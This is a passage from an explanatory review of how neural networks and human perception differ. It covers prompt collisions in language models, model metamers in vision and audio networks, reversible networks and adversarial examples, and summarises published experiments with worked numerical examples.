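The counting argument also applies to language models on real computers. The version of Llama 3.1 with about 8 billion weights has 4,096 activations in its last-token state. At 16 bits each, they allow at most 2 to the power 65,536 states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than states, and some of those prompts must produce the same last-token state. The argument doesn't extend to the combined states of all the tokens, because a longer prompt has more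 token states.

Most of those prompts would be gibberish, and searches of ordinary text have found no collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models. In the Llama model, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first stage and 0.62 apart at the last. Because computers round numbers, they used a very small tolerance, counting two states as a collision if their activations agreed to within about one part in 100,000.

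They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the model's internal states. It works one position at a time, trying tokens until one produces the observed state. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts. However, the program needs the states of all the tokens, and recovering a prompt efficiently from the last state alone remains unsolved.

Coarser rounding produces collisions. When von Strauss rounded the activations of a Llama model to 8 bits, no two prompts in a large sample had the same state. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs shared a state. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, but the model's activations could still take many more values.

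At the precision that models normally use, rounding can make two repetitive prompts indistinguishable to the model. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied what happens when a prompt repeats its last token one more time. Transformers combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages, and one more repetition hardly changes the average of a long sequence. For example, the average of one 0 and a hundred 1s is about 0.9901, and another 1 raises it to about 0.9902. Both round to 0.990 at three decimal places.

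Barbero and colleagues proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. In the language model Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision for strings of about 50 ones, although adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The exact criterion can therefore give different results for the same network depending on how the computer rounds numbers.

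### Differences that a network encodes but does not use

A trained network's activations usually contain no random noise, so the same input gives essentially the same numbers every time. A researcher can therefore detect very small differences between two inputs, and the researcher chooses any tolerance. In a nervous system, noise limits what a single response can reveal.

Suppose noise shifts each reading of h by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. An observer gets one reading for a true value of 0.50 and one for 0.58, and guesses that the higher reading belongs to the higher value. The guess is right about 76 per cent of the time. For 0.50 and 0.66, it is right about 92 per cent of the time. If the observer must be right 75 per cent of the time for a difference to count as noticeable, the just noticeable difference is slightly less than 0.08, and more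 noise would make it larger.

Noise with a known upper limit may be too small to merge any states. Von Strauss proves that finitely many distinct states stay distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. For example, the values 0.50 and 0.58 cannot become equal if each moves by less than 0.04.

Even without noise, a difference in the activations may have no effect on the output. Whether it does depends on the readout, the part of the system that turns activations into a response. Suppose a stage has two units whose activations equal the two input values, x1 and x2, and the readout outputs "yes" if they add up to more than 1.3. The stage has different activations for (0.9, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.3), but both pairs add up to 1.5, so the readout outputs "yes" for both.

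Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that does this on a much larger scale. Every step is reversible, so in principle no two images can have the same final state. The final state contains as many numbers as the image, but the label depends on only 1,000 of them, one score for each category. The classifier's error rate was 29.5 per cent, about the same as some conventional networks but higher than ResNet50's 24.7 per cent.

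The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one image with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The network could distinguish the new picture from the first image under the exact criterion but not under the decision criterion.

The unused numbers can contain information that is relevant to the task. In a simpler experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network to classify points as lying on a small sphere or a large one. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they could move points from one sphere to the other without changing its answer. They then trained a second classifier on the numbers in the final state that the original readout had ignored, and it classified the moved points correctly.

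Language models also encode differences that don't affect a particular output. Nikolaou and colleagues added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to the end of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The models they tested predicted "dog" as the next word every time, but the last-token states were all different. If a language model always outputs its most likely next token, the decision criterion sorts prompts into no more classes than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

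A difference that doesn't affect one output may still affect another. The Wikipedia passages did not change the next word, but they might change the probabilities of other words or influence a longer answer. The decision criterion therefore depends on which output the researcher examines. An image classifier trained only to name animals may give a terrier and a poodle the same label, but a new readout trained to name breeds might separate them without changing the earlier stages.

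## Model metamers and whether people recognise them

The counting argument shows that nearly every image has an exact metamer at a small late stage, but it doesn't show what those metamers look like. Researchers study this by synthesizing model metamers, inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage as a natural image or sound (the reference stimulus), and asking people what they see or hear.

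In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues synthesized model metamers for networks that model sight and hearing. Most of the evidence from human participants comes from a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues.

### Synthesizing a metamer

The algorithm changes an input until the network responds to it as it does to the reference:

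1. Run the reference stimulus through the network and record the activations at the chosen stage as A.
2. Create an input of white noise, in which every pixel or sound sample is random.
3. Run the noise through the network and record its activations at the same stage as A′.
4. Compute the normalised error, ||A − A′|| / ||A||. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
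5. Calculate how a tiny change in each input value would affect the error, and adjust all the input values slightly in the direction that reduces it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the error is very small.

This is gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but here the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

In the toy eye, suppose the reference is the light (2, 3, 2, 3), so A is (5, 5, 5), and the noise is (1, 0, 4, 1), so A′ is (1, 4, 5). Sensor 1 reads 4 units too low, sensor 2 reads 1 unit too low and sensor 3 is correct. The normalised error is about 0.48.

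Gradient descent raises each band in proportion to the total shortfall of the sensors that read it. The totals for the four bands are 4, 5, 1 and 0. Adding a quarter of each total to its band gives the light (2, 1.25, 4.25, 1), with readings of (3.25, 5.5, 5.25) and an error of about 0.21. After many more steps, the light settles at (3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5), with readings of exactly (5, 5, 5).

The result is a metamer of the reference but not a copy, because the algorithm uses only the sensors' readings and cannot recover what the sensors discard. No step changes the amount of the invisible pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), so the amount in the final light comes entirely from the noise. In a deep network, the ignored directions vary from one input to another and the separation is less clean, but the noise still supplies much of what the network does not constrain.

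Feather and colleagues chose white noise so that the search would not favour any category of object. The algorithm needs no labels and works at any stage, provided every operation up to that point is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate the effect of a tiny change in the input.

Gradient descent can stall before it finds a good match, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its activations had to resemble those of the reference much more closely than the activations of two randomly chosen training examples resemble each other. The researchers measured resemblance with two kinds of correlation and the ratio of signal to error, and a metamer had to pass on all three. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the reference. For networks trained without labels, the team added a simple classifier for this check.

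The metamers therefore meet a tolerance criterion at the chosen stage and the decision criterion at the end. The tolerance threshold is low because it is based on unrelated photographs, but the metamers generally passed it easily, with correlations close to 1. The small differences in how well they matched did not predict whether people could recognise them. A late-stage metamer can look nothing like its reference because their activations at earlier stages usually differed.

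### Why people were asked to recognise the metamers

For any reference, such as a photograph of a dog, Feather and colleagues distinguish four sets of stimuli:

| | For people | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | everything people would call a dog | everything the network labels "dog" |
| Metameric | everything people cannot tell apart from the photograph | everything that produces the same activations at the chosen stage |

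An image that people cannot tell apart from the photograph of a dog also looks like a dog to them. The network likewise labels an image "dog" if its activations match the photograph's. The experiment tests whether these matching images, the network's metamers, also look like dogs to people.

If the network discards only information that people don't need to recognise a dog, even the metamers from its last stage will be recognisable. If it discards something people do need, some metamers will stop looking like dogs, and the stage at which this happens indicates where the network departs from human perception.

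A classic metamer experiment would instead test whether people can tell the metamer from the photograph. Feather and colleagues thought this test was too strict for networks trained on a single task. People use their eyes for much more than naming animals, so they can notice a change in the grass behind a dog. A network trained only to name animals doesn't need to represent the grass. Even if it perfectly reproduced the processing people use to name a dog, its metamers could have different grass, and people would then be able to tell them from the photograph.

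A metamer that fails the recognition test also fails the stricter test of being indistinguishable from the original, because people who cannot see a dog in it can tell it from a photograph of one. Every unrecognisable metamer therefore forms, with its original, a pair of stimuli that people distinguish but the network, at that stage, does not.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. A network that copied every pixel would pass perfectly, because the only metamer of each photograph would be the photograph itself, yet it would have none of the invariances that people use to recognise a dog from a new angle. Feather and colleagues therefore treat recognisable metamers as a necessary but not sufficient condition for matching human invariances. If people can recognise metamers from a network's early stages, that is also weak evidence that the network is human-like, because those stages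 have discarded little information.

### Recognition at early and late stages

Feather and colleagues first tested five image networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. All had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Twenty-two people saw photographs and metamers one at a time, each followed by a burst of visual noise. They then clicked an icon to choose one of 16 categories. Random guesses would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

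A second experiment with 21 people covered five networks trained on larger datasets. Two were image networks from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. Another was a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from later stages less well, and at the last stages they were close to guessing. The networks still classified the metamers about as well as the original photographs. The gap between people and the network was statistically significant for every network, as was the change in that gap across stages.

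Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers at those stages. If the metamers had looked like other objects, the wrong answers should have clustered, with metamers of dogs often mistaken for bears, for example.

The results were similar for hearing. Two networks had learned to recognise spoken words from cochleagrams, which record how the sound energy at each frequency changes over time and are modelled on the inner ear. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and identified the middle word from 793 possibilities by typing part of it and picking from the matches. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise even though the networks still identified the right word.

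Training with labels may cause the problem. A network that learns only to sort pictures into 1,000 categories can ignore anything that does not help it choose between them, and people do not learn to see that way. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Training rewards these networks for producing similar activations for altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops. Some of the methods also reward different activations for different pictures.

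Three of the self-supervised networks had the same architecture as ResNet50, and one was based on AlexNet. In experiments with 21 and 23 people, some of these networks produced more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages than comparable networks trained with labels. Recognition accuracy still approached chance at the final stages, so training with labels is not necessary for the mismatch between networks and people. Training might still cause the mismatch, because self-supervised networks also learn to treat different inputs as alike.

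Metamers might also be hard to recognise because image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. A network might, for example, classify a field of fur-like noise as a dog. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings, reduces this tendency because texture no longer reveals the category. Feather and colleagues generated metamers for a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way and showed them to 21 people. The metamers were about as hard to recognise as those of the standard networks, and statistical tests found no sign of a difference.

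Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised natural images more reliably.

### Exact metamers from a reversible network

Metamers found by gradient descent are approximate. A reversible network allows researchers to construct metamers that match exactly at the output, without any search.

The toy eye becomes reversible if we add a fourth reading equal to b1, the first band. We can then work out the light from all four readings, since the second band is sensor 1 minus the first band, and so on. We can make a metamer of (2, 3, 2, 3) by keeping its sensor readings of (5, 5, 5) and taking the fourth reading from another light. If that light has 4 units in its first band, the result is (4, 1, 4, 1), which gives exactly the same three sensor readings.

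Jacobsen and colleagues call this approach metameric sampling. They used it to make the pictures described earlier, which combine one image's category scores with a second image's remaining numbers and look like the second image. The method also worked on a smaller network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

These metamers are easy to recognise, but as the wrong thing. Late-stage metamers therefore do not have to look like noise.

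Mixing the numbers from two images does not always produce a realistic input. If the other light in the example had 6 units in its first band, the result would be (6, −1, 6, −1), which is impossible because a real light can't have a negative amount in any band. Jacobsen and colleagues note that their mixed images would follow the same distribution as natural ones only if the scores were statistically independent of the other numbers. Still, the mixed ImageNet images looked close to natural.

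The images also match only in their scores, because a reversible network never gives two different images the same complete final state. The experiment therefore shows which differences between images don't affect the network's classification, while Feather and colleagues also matched whole stages before the output.

Reversible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues checked the result on ResNet152, a conventional image network. They used gradient descent to adjust one image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as another. Again, the two images could show different objects.

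### Whether the search finds unrepresentative metamers

Each photograph has a vast number of metamers at a late stage, and the search returns only one for each starting point, so the unrecognisable metamers could be atypical of their class.

The objection does not affect the basic finding. A network shares human invariances only if people recognise all its metamers, so one unrecognisable metamer is enough to establish a difference. But the choice of sample can affect how common such metamers seem and how much they matter.

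How common noise-like metamers are depends on which images are counted. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so a metamer drawn at random from all the images in a class may well look like noise too, and in this sense the search may return quite typical members. But networks in everyday use receive photographs, which hardly ever include noise-like metamers. A search that starts from noise is therefore a poor guide to how often a network would confuse two photographs.

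The toy eye shows how much the choice of search can matter. The reference is now a flat light, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which also gives readings of (5, 5, 5). The table shows the metamer that each of three searches would find.

| Search | Light found |
|---|---|
| Start from the noise (1, 0, 4, 1) with no other preference | (3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5) |
| Prefer lights whose neighbouring bands are equal | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
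| Prefer lights as far as possible from the reference | (0, 5, 0, 5) or (5, 0, 5, 0) |

The search rule favours equal bands, so it recovers the flat reference perfectly, even though the sensors cannot distinguish the reference from the other lights in the table. Someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the sensors had recorded the flatness of the reference.

For images, researchers can introduce such a preference by adding a penalty to the error. A smoothness penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages noise and favours images that are more like photographs. Feather and colleagues tried one on a standard AlexNet, along with a penalty for pixel values outside the normal range. In a test with 20 people, the penalties made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, though still much harder than those an adversarially trained AlexNet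 produced without any penalty.

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier studies disagreed because they differed in the penalty they used. Some researchers had concluded that late stages discard information people need. Others, who had generally used penalties that favour natural-looking images, had obtained images that clearly resembled the reference.

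Nanda and colleagues compared three searches for metamers on the same networks: one without a penalty, one with penalties that favour natural-looking images, and one with a penalty that pushes the image away from the reference. The third search measured distance with a formula that approximates human judgments of similarity. For a standard ResNet50, the first search produced images that looked much more like the initial noise than like the reference, and the second restored some of the reference's colour patterns. The third search produced metamers that looked nothing like the reference, even for adversarially trained networks.

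They also surveyed people about images made without a penalty. In one task, people decided whether a synthesized image looked more like the reference photograph or the noise from which the search had started. People chose the photograph 5 per cent of the time for a standard ResNet50 and never for ResNet18 or VGG16. In another task, people matched synthesized images to three photographs. They scored between 33 and 38 per cent for the three networks, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Neither task required anyone to name an object, so asking for categories does not fully explain the poor recognition in the study by Feather and colleagues.

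Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks with the search that has no penalty. This seems reasonable, because penalties that favour natural-looking images can make a network appear to retain more than it does, while the opposite penalty makes every network look equally bad. But the search without a penalty is also biased, because it stays close to the noise wherever the network does not constrain the image.

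Changing the noise makes little difference. Nanda and colleagues found that the starting image had no significant effect on their measure of agreement with people. Feather and colleagues tried different noise starts and gradient descent settings, which changed the look of the metamers somewhat but left recognition poor. Starting from photographs can make a bigger difference, as Broderick and colleagues found with metamers of simpler models of vision. The check on ResNet152 suggests that, for an image network, such a metamer no longer looks like noise but doesn't look like the reference either.

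Another way to narrow the search is to match several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, reduced the error for each network in a group in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps in all. With four conventional image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and a ConvNeXt), the late-stage metamers were recognisable, while those of single networks were not. Because an image that matches all four networks is a metamer for each of them, each network's classes contain recognisable images, other than the reference, that a search on that network alone tends to miss.

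Even so, the individual networks' classes also contain the unrecognisable images. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition of the metamers using other networks rather than human participants. They point out that those networks sometimes misclassified images that people could clearly identify, so the networks' scores are only a rough substitute for human ones.

### Searching with an image generator

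In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) present a method that seems to contradict the finding about late stages. They look for images that keep one output unit active, such as the unit for "cup", while differing as much as possible from a reference at a chosen stage. They call this stretching the stage. The method uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. In each round, the algorithm tries 50 candidate images, keeps the best and varies them.

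Researchers tested ResNet50 by stretching the pixels, a middle stage or a late stage. Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose one of 12 categories. For the standard network, people recognised the images best when the researchers had stretched the late stage. Metamers, by contrast, become less recognisable at later stages.

Tausani and colleagues also made ordinary metamers with Feather and colleagues' algorithm and tested other networks on both kinds of image. All the images came from the standard ResNet50. Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy of standard networks, followed by that of adversarially trained ones.

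| Stage | Metamers matched at this stage | Images stretched at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% / 98.9% | 39.7% / 22.4% |
| Middle | 93.9% / 88.3% | 47.6% / 25.6% |
| Late | 31.0% / 12.1% | 77.9% / 63.6% |

At the late stage, the stretched images were far more recognisable than the metamers. But a late-stage metamer matches every activation at that stage, whereas an image stretched there is as different as possible at that stage and only has to keep one output unit active. The stretched images are therefore not late-stage metamers, and their recognisability is little evidence of how typical the unrecognisable metamers are.

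The method also relies on an image generator, a separate network trained to turn lists of 4,096 numbers into realistic pictures. The evolutionary algorithm varies the lists, so the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. Tausani and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, but they also say the generator seems to pull the search strongly towards natural images. They avoided newer generators because those would have favoured photographic detail even more.

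The generator alone cannot explain the high scores in the last row, since it also produced the poorly recognised images in the pixel and middle rows. But measuring how much it contributed would require a comparison without it.

The late-stage metamers in this comparison may also have been poor matches. Tausani and colleagues report an average distance of 357 between these metamers and their references at that stage, compared with 385 between two natural photographs of the same category. If the first figure is right, the metamers were barely closer to their references than natural photographs were, although the paper describes them as far closer. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, the distance was about 8, compared with 239 for natural photographs. The low scores of 31 and 12 per cent could therefore be partly due to a failed search. Feather and colleagues reported much better matches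 in their own experiments, so this problem does not affect their results.

### Which networks researchers have tested

The networks in the 2023 study are several generations old, and the two 2025 studies did not bring the evidence up to date. The newest architecture in the groups that Lukas and colleagues tested is ConvNeXt, from 2022. The several vision transformers they included produced unrecognisable late-stage metamers when matched singly. Matching four standard transformers at once did not solve the problem, unlike matching four conventional networks. Tausani and colleagues applied their method to two vision transformers, one of them from CLIP, but tested the resulting images only on other networks.

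Neither study tested a general-purpose model that can discuss pictures in words. Synthesizing metamers requires access to a network's activations and gradients, so outside researchers could apply the method to models with published weights but not to those that companies offer only as a service. The results might differ, because a model that has to answer many kinds of question about a picture may need to retain more of it than a network that only names an object. For the same reason, the stricter test of whether people can see any difference would be less unfair to such a model.

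Xu and colleagues extended metamers to graph neural networks, which process items joined by links. They started with random features for the items, or random links between them, and adjusted them by gradient descent until the activations matched those of a real graph. Several standard networks produced nearly the same activations for very different graphs, and changes to the networks' design and training reduced this effect but did not remove it.

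People cannot recognise a large table of features at a glance, so Xu and colleagues replaced the human test with a formula. If S is the similarity of the two graphs and M is the share of items that keep their label, the score is

S × M + (1 − S) × (1 − M)

When the similarity is 0.1 and 95 per cent of labels are unchanged, the score is 0.14, which counts as excessive invariance. But a network that ignored irrelevant features would also get a low score, because the formula treats all features as equally important. Without people's judgments or some other standard of relevance, the score cannot distinguish harmful invariance from useful invariance.

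## Adversarial examples and the differences that people miss

People can tell an unrecognisable metamer from its reference, but the network's responses at the matched stage do not distinguish them. Adversarial examples reverse this, since they are inputs altered so slightly that people see no relevant change, although the network's output changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs of various things until AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

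### Defining an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label that a network gives to an image x. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Finding the very smallest change is hard, so researchers usually set a limit ε on its size and accept any change within it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call x* an adversarial example of a correctly labelled image x if it meets two conditions:

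- f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- the distance between x* and x is at most ε

Neither condition mentions people. They come in through an assumption, namely that no change within the limit alters the label a person would give.

Tramèr and colleagues also define the opposite failure, in which a change to an image alters the label people give it but not the network's label. Jacobsen and colleagues had already described a version with no limit on the size of the change. Their version includes images that match the reference at an intermediate stage of the network, so it covers metamers that people put in a different category from the reference.

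| | Network responds the same | Network responds differently |
|---|---|---|
| People see the same thing | shared invariance | adversarial example |
| People see different things | unrecognisable metamer | shared discrimination |

One picture can illustrate both failures, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a network labels it "dog" but people still see a cat. The altered picture is an adversarial example when compared with the original. It illustrates the other failure when compared with a photograph of a dog that the network labels correctly, because the network puts the two in the same class and people do not.

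The size of a change to an image is a crude measure of whether people will notice it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random speckle of the same total size to the original photograph, which still showed a goldfinch. They also manually edited images of handwritten digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, and people read the edited image as a different digit in 88 per cent of cases.

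The definition also leaves open whether people can see any difference between the two images. It requires only that they give both the same label, so they might notice some speckle and still call the animal a cat. An adversarial example therefore shows that people merge the two images under the decision criterion, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can tell them apart in some other way.

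A changed label is a stricter test of whether a network distinguishes two images than a changed activation. If two images get different labels, their activations must differ at every stage, but activations can differ without changing the label. Brightening one pixel by a single step, for example, usually changes some activations slightly and leaves the label the same. Under the exact criterion, a network therefore distinguishes countless pairs of images that look the same to people. In an adversarial example, the difference that people miss also changes the label.

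### How small changes add up

Researchers can use gradients to search for adversarial examples, as they do for metamers. When they search for a metamer, they keep the activations close to a target but don't limit how much the image changes, whereas for an adversarial example they change the image only slightly and try to move the output away from its original value.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel that made it misclassify every digit in the training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

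Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this by the way a weighted sum behaves when it has many inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. To raise the sum as much as possible without changing any input by more than ε, increase every input that has a positive weight by ε and decrease every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the sum upwards. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the sum rises by

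ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each changes by one step, or 1/255, and the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the sum rises by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

That shift is large enough to take the probability of "dog" from 5 per cent to 95 per cent in a classifier that converts the sum into a probability with the usual logistic function. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the changes would cancel out. With all the weights at plus or minus 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

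The number of inputs matters too. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 values, and the same calculation gives a shift of 0.03. This comparison assumes that the weights are equally large in both cases. If training made the weights proportionally smaller for bigger images, the shift would not grow with image size.

A linear classifier can fail in this way, which counts against the earlier idea that adversarial examples come from the complicated, non-linear shape of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by up to 0.25. These changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

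Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave much like linear ones. A ReLU, for instance, passes positive values on unchanged. As evidence, they treated several networks as linear and calculated the most damaging change to each image in a single step. One network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting digits, and its confidence in the wrong answers averaged 97.6 per cent. The changes had moved these images well past the border between two categories.

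*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. The inputs to a ReLU network fall into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A photograph and its adversarial copy turned out to lie in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same one if the linear account were literally true. The path between them was also less linear than a path in a random direction.

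The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. It does rule out the literal version, but a path can cross many borders between regions and still be almost straight if the slope changes little at each one. Small changes could still add up along such a path. The linear account is also incomplete, because it explains how many tiny changes can have a large effect but not why training gives a network weights that respond to patterns people ignore.

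### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the patterns people ignore are useful. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with particular categories, and training a network only for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over a pattern that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst change allowed within a set limit.

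A feature can be very useful without being robust. Suppose two features of an image help separate dogs from cats. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but it varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how often a classifier would be right if it used the sign of just one feature, before and after someone shifts that feature by 0.15 towards the wrong category.

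| Property used | Unaltered images | After a shift of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 80% |
| Second | 98% | 16% |

Training for accuracy favours the second property, and an adversary can reverse it with a change that barely affects the first.

To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and choose a new label for it.
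2. Alter the photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network gives it the new label.
3. Store the altered photograph with the new label. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on these pictures alone.
5. Test the fresh network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every picture in a category the same new label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

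| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because, with fixed labels, a network that learned from visible shapes would learn to label dogs as cats and would get normal photographs wrong. The 43.7 per cent accuracy must therefore come from the slight alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict their labels.

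The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on altered pictures made with a ResNet50. ResNet50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from these pictures.

A second experiment in the same work used what were in effect model metamers. For each training photograph, the reference, Ilyas and colleagues took another photograph at random and adjusted it until its activations at the last stage before the label nearly matched those of the reference. With an ordinary network, the results tended to look like the starting photograph. New networks trained on these pictures, with the labels of the references, still classified normal photographs well, though they had almost no resistance to adversarial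 examples. So a metamer that looks like the wrong thing to people can still contain information about its reference that helps to classify real photographs.

This doesn't show that every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention Preetum Nakkiran's method for making adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The distinction matters for comparisons with people because a useful pattern is a real property of photographs that a network detects and people may overlook, whereas a bug is a quirk of one network.

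Researchers also disagree about whether the useful patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test. If the patterns are as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The fixed-label experiment shows only that the patterns help to sort photographs into the training categories.

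The patterns may be more familiar to human vision than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Changing only the whiskers could alter the output of a network that relies heavily on them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a way to make such content visible by averaging several networks' alterations of a photograph, which removes much of the noise specific to each network. In one case, the average contained shapes like a frog.

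### Giving one image the activations of another

A changed label is weak evidence of what happens inside the network. The altered image might have activations typical of its new category, or unusual ones that merely fall on the wrong side of a decision boundary. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) targeted the activations themselves. Given a source image and a guide image of something else, they searched for a slightly altered version of the source whose activations at a chosen stage were as close as possible to the guide's. They call the result a feature adversary.

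Sabour and colleagues usually let each pixel value change by at most 10 out of 255 and saw little or no trace of the guide in the altered pictures. In a test of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, on 100 random pairs, the altered picture never kept the source's label, and it got the guide's label 95 per cent of the time. For several other networks, the latter figure was between 97 and 100 per cent.

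The altered pictures' activations resembled those of normal photographs. In 71 per cent of the CaffeNet cases, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training photographs. Sabour and colleagues also compared each altered picture with photographs close to the guide and found nothing unusual about it.

A feature adversary is therefore an adversarial example of its source and an approximate metamer of its guide. To people, the altered picture looks much more like the source than the guide, but in the network's representation at that stage it is closer to the guide. Rescaling the distances cannot remove this conflict, because it does not change which of the two is closer.

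The matches are looser than those Feather and colleagues required for metamers, and they depend on the network. On average, other networks also misclassified 54 per cent of the feature adversaries made for one network, but they usually did not give them the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues judged by eye that the alterations were negligible, which does not measure what people can discriminate.

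### Whether people register the alterations

Several experiments have tested how people respond to adversarial images. When a picture of a dog is altered so that a network classifies it as a cat, the effect on people is hard to detect because the intact dog overwhelms any faint pattern of a cat. Earlier work dealt with this by showing images very briefly, and found that adversarial examples that fool many networks also influence people at these short exposures.

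*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test. Thirty-eight people briefly saw an altered picture, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between its true category and the one the alteration was meant to suggest, such as dog and cat. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same alteration added upside down, which keeps the amount of speckle the same but largely removes its effect on networks. The upright alterations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the inverted ones.

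The alterations were large for this kind of research, at up to 32 steps out of 255, and may have covered up important parts of the animals. Even with unlimited time, people made more errors with the intended alterations (13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this could account for some of the effect.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labelled images. Five of their eight experiments used abstract patterns that networks label as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel", rather than altered photographs. Two hundred people saw 48 such patterns, each with the machine's label and a label taken from another pattern. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

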